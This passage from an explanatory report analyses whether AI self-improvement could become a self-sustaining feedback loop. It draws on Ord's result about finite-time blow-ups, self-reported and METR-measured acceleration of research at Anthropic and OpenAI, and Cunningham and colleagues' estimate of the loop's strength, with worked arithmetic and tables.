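| Same gain, same length | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gain grows by a tenth each round (31%, 34%, 38%...), same length | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| Same gain, each round 10% shorter | 14 | infinite after 5 years |
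| Same gain, each round 10% shorter until a round takes one month | 14 | 26 |

Only the third row has a finite-time blow-up. Its rounds last 0.5, 0.45, 0.405 years and so on, which add up to five years, so infinitely many rounds fit into that time. In the first two rows, only 20 rounds fit into ten years, and 20 finite gains can't add up to infinity, however large they are.

In August 2026 Ord proved the general result that a system improving in separate rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if the lengths of all its rounds add up to a finite total while its gains add up without limit. Very large gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If skill squared itself every six months, going from 2 to 4, 16 and 256, its doubling time would shrink towards zero, yet skill would be finite at every date. Small gains are enough if the rounds shorten fast enough. A slight difference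 in how fast they shorten can decide the outcome. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on add up without limit, but if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, they all fit into about 100 years (own arithmetic).

The equation for the software loop allows a blow-up more easily because it is continuous, as if AI systems could use every improvement immediately. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, improving a model's initial training takes months, and changing the software around a model can take seconds. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. He considers a path like the fourth row plausible, in which growth accelerates while AI takes over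 more of the research, then continues at a high but constant rate, and finally slows as the systems approach some limit.

A path without a blow-up isn't necessarily slower in practice. Suppose the first round took six months, the second 1/2 of that time, the third 1/3, and so on. Skill would never become infinite, but after four years a round would take less than three hours, compared with more than five weeks in the third row (own arithmetic). Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

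Release dates are a poor measure of how long a round now takes. OpenAI released GPT-5 29 months after GPT-4, but GPT-5.6 followed only 11 months after GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores just one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, which is too small a gain to count as a new generation. These dates show that AI generations are far shorter than human ones, but not whether they are getting shorter. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists the length of a development cycle as something to measure, along with how well improvements carry over into the next system.

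### Measured acceleration

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) argued that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside AI companies. Nearly all such evidence is self-reported.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | up about 8-fold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
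| How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from AI at Anthropic | about 4-fold in April 2026 | staff, about themselves |
| Productivity gain from AI among technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold in early 2026 | workers, about themselves, in a METR survey |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run AI for coding | up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
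| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Pace of capability gains at Anthropic | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data |

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published only totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings. In its September post, Anthropic said that the share was under 1% in February and that its own models had made the ratings.

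Measured gains on individual tasks are much larger than the measured gain in overall progress, partly because people remain a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude wrote most of the code. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole project moves only about 1.5 times as fast (own arithmetic).

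METR's estimate, published in November 2026, is the only one in the table that an outside organisation made from a company's internal data. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR worked with Anthropic from August to October, examined the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. On Anthropic's index of test results, progress had sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings don't clearly conflict, because METR's interval includes values well below two.

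The estimate's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the cuts make the work harder to check but says the details could help others go faster. He also reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

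If the estimate is right and computing power contributed at its usual pace, software must have improved about three times as fast as before. This is our own arithmetic, based on Tadepalli's figure of 46% for software's share of progress.

A sustained speed-up would also need more than one jump in researcher quality. In the earlier example of the wider economy, with β at 3, a sudden doubling of researcher quality lost half its effect on growth within about 21 years. AI software improves about threefold a year, so with λ and β both at 1, the same doubling would lose half its effect within about four and a half months (own arithmetic). If progress at Anthropic has stayed twice as fast for most of a year, AI has probably kept improving the work of researchers there throughout.

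### The strength of the loop

Faster progress doesn't prove that the feedback loop can sustain itself, because other inputs, such as staff and computing power, have also been growing. AI can make these inputs more productive without removing the need for them to grow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, to distinguish a self-sustaining loop from one that depends on growth in other inputs. Each improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds when the number is above 1, but its effects shrink when the number is below 1, even if progress is fast. A system could cross this threshold before anyone notices an acceleration.

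Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

- the returns ratio λ/β, which they put at 1 because software efficiency and research input have both been growing about threefold a year;
- the effect of software efficiency on capability, which is 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold improvement;
- the effect of capability on research, meaning how much research effort rises with each ECI point.

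For the product to exceed 1, each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Nobody has measured this effect directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with little clear benefit to engineers, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that range, as they estimated, the gain was 9% per point. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and research also needs computing power.

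The loop has a strength of about 0.6 at 9% per point. Its strength for human researchers in the twentieth century was at most about 0.2, because skill rose by 0.7% for each 1% of new ideas and would have needed to rise by 3.7% for growth to explode (own arithmetic). Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that the AI loop could be much stronger than the human one and still too weak to sustain itself.

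A loop of this strength can still multiply the effect of an improvement by about 2.5, because each improvement leads to another 0.6 times its size, then one 0.36 times the size of the original, and so on (own arithmetic). METR's finding of nearly doubled progress is therefore compatible with a loop below the threshold.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of this rate that Cunningham and colleagues collected, assuming in each case that research input triples every year (own arithmetic).

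| Software progress per year | Returns ratio | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training of small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training, the central value) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point would be enough with the highest estimate. But research input may have grown more than threefold a year, because OpenAI now uses much more computing power to run AI for coding. If it grew ninefold a year, the gain needed at the central value would double to about 31%.

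Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to express researcher quality in terms of extra copies. Older studies of the trade-off between training a model and running it for longer imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. If companies divide their spending efficiently, the effect on research is this gain in AI labour multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. That share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold. At the lower end of the range, even 100% would fall just short (own arithmetic). The actual share is unknown, and the trade-off may have changed since those studies.

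### How far the human precedent applies

The argument for the human precedent is that the basic equation has changed little. Better researchers have the same effect on it as more researchers, ideas still get harder to find, and a feedback loop below the threshold raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising. Earlier inventions also automated parts of research without raising long-run growth. At Anthropic, AI still works mainly as an assistant, and people have to review its output. AI may also improve mainly at narrow, easily checked tasks. In that case, Cunningham and colleagues argue, software efficiency could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the wider economy.

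But AI removes the features of human life that kept the loop weak and slow, so a century in which those features held can't show what happens without them. The loop's strength also may not stay constant. Human teaching changed slowly, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of AI capability on research has been rising, with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helping researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points hides such a rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would have been about 19% per point, above the central threshold (own arithmetic).

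The precedent is therefore a better guide to how the loop works than to how strong it will become. Companies could measure its strength in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials to measure how much each gain in capability adds to productivity. They also suggest a cheap survey of research managers to find out how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other. The managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
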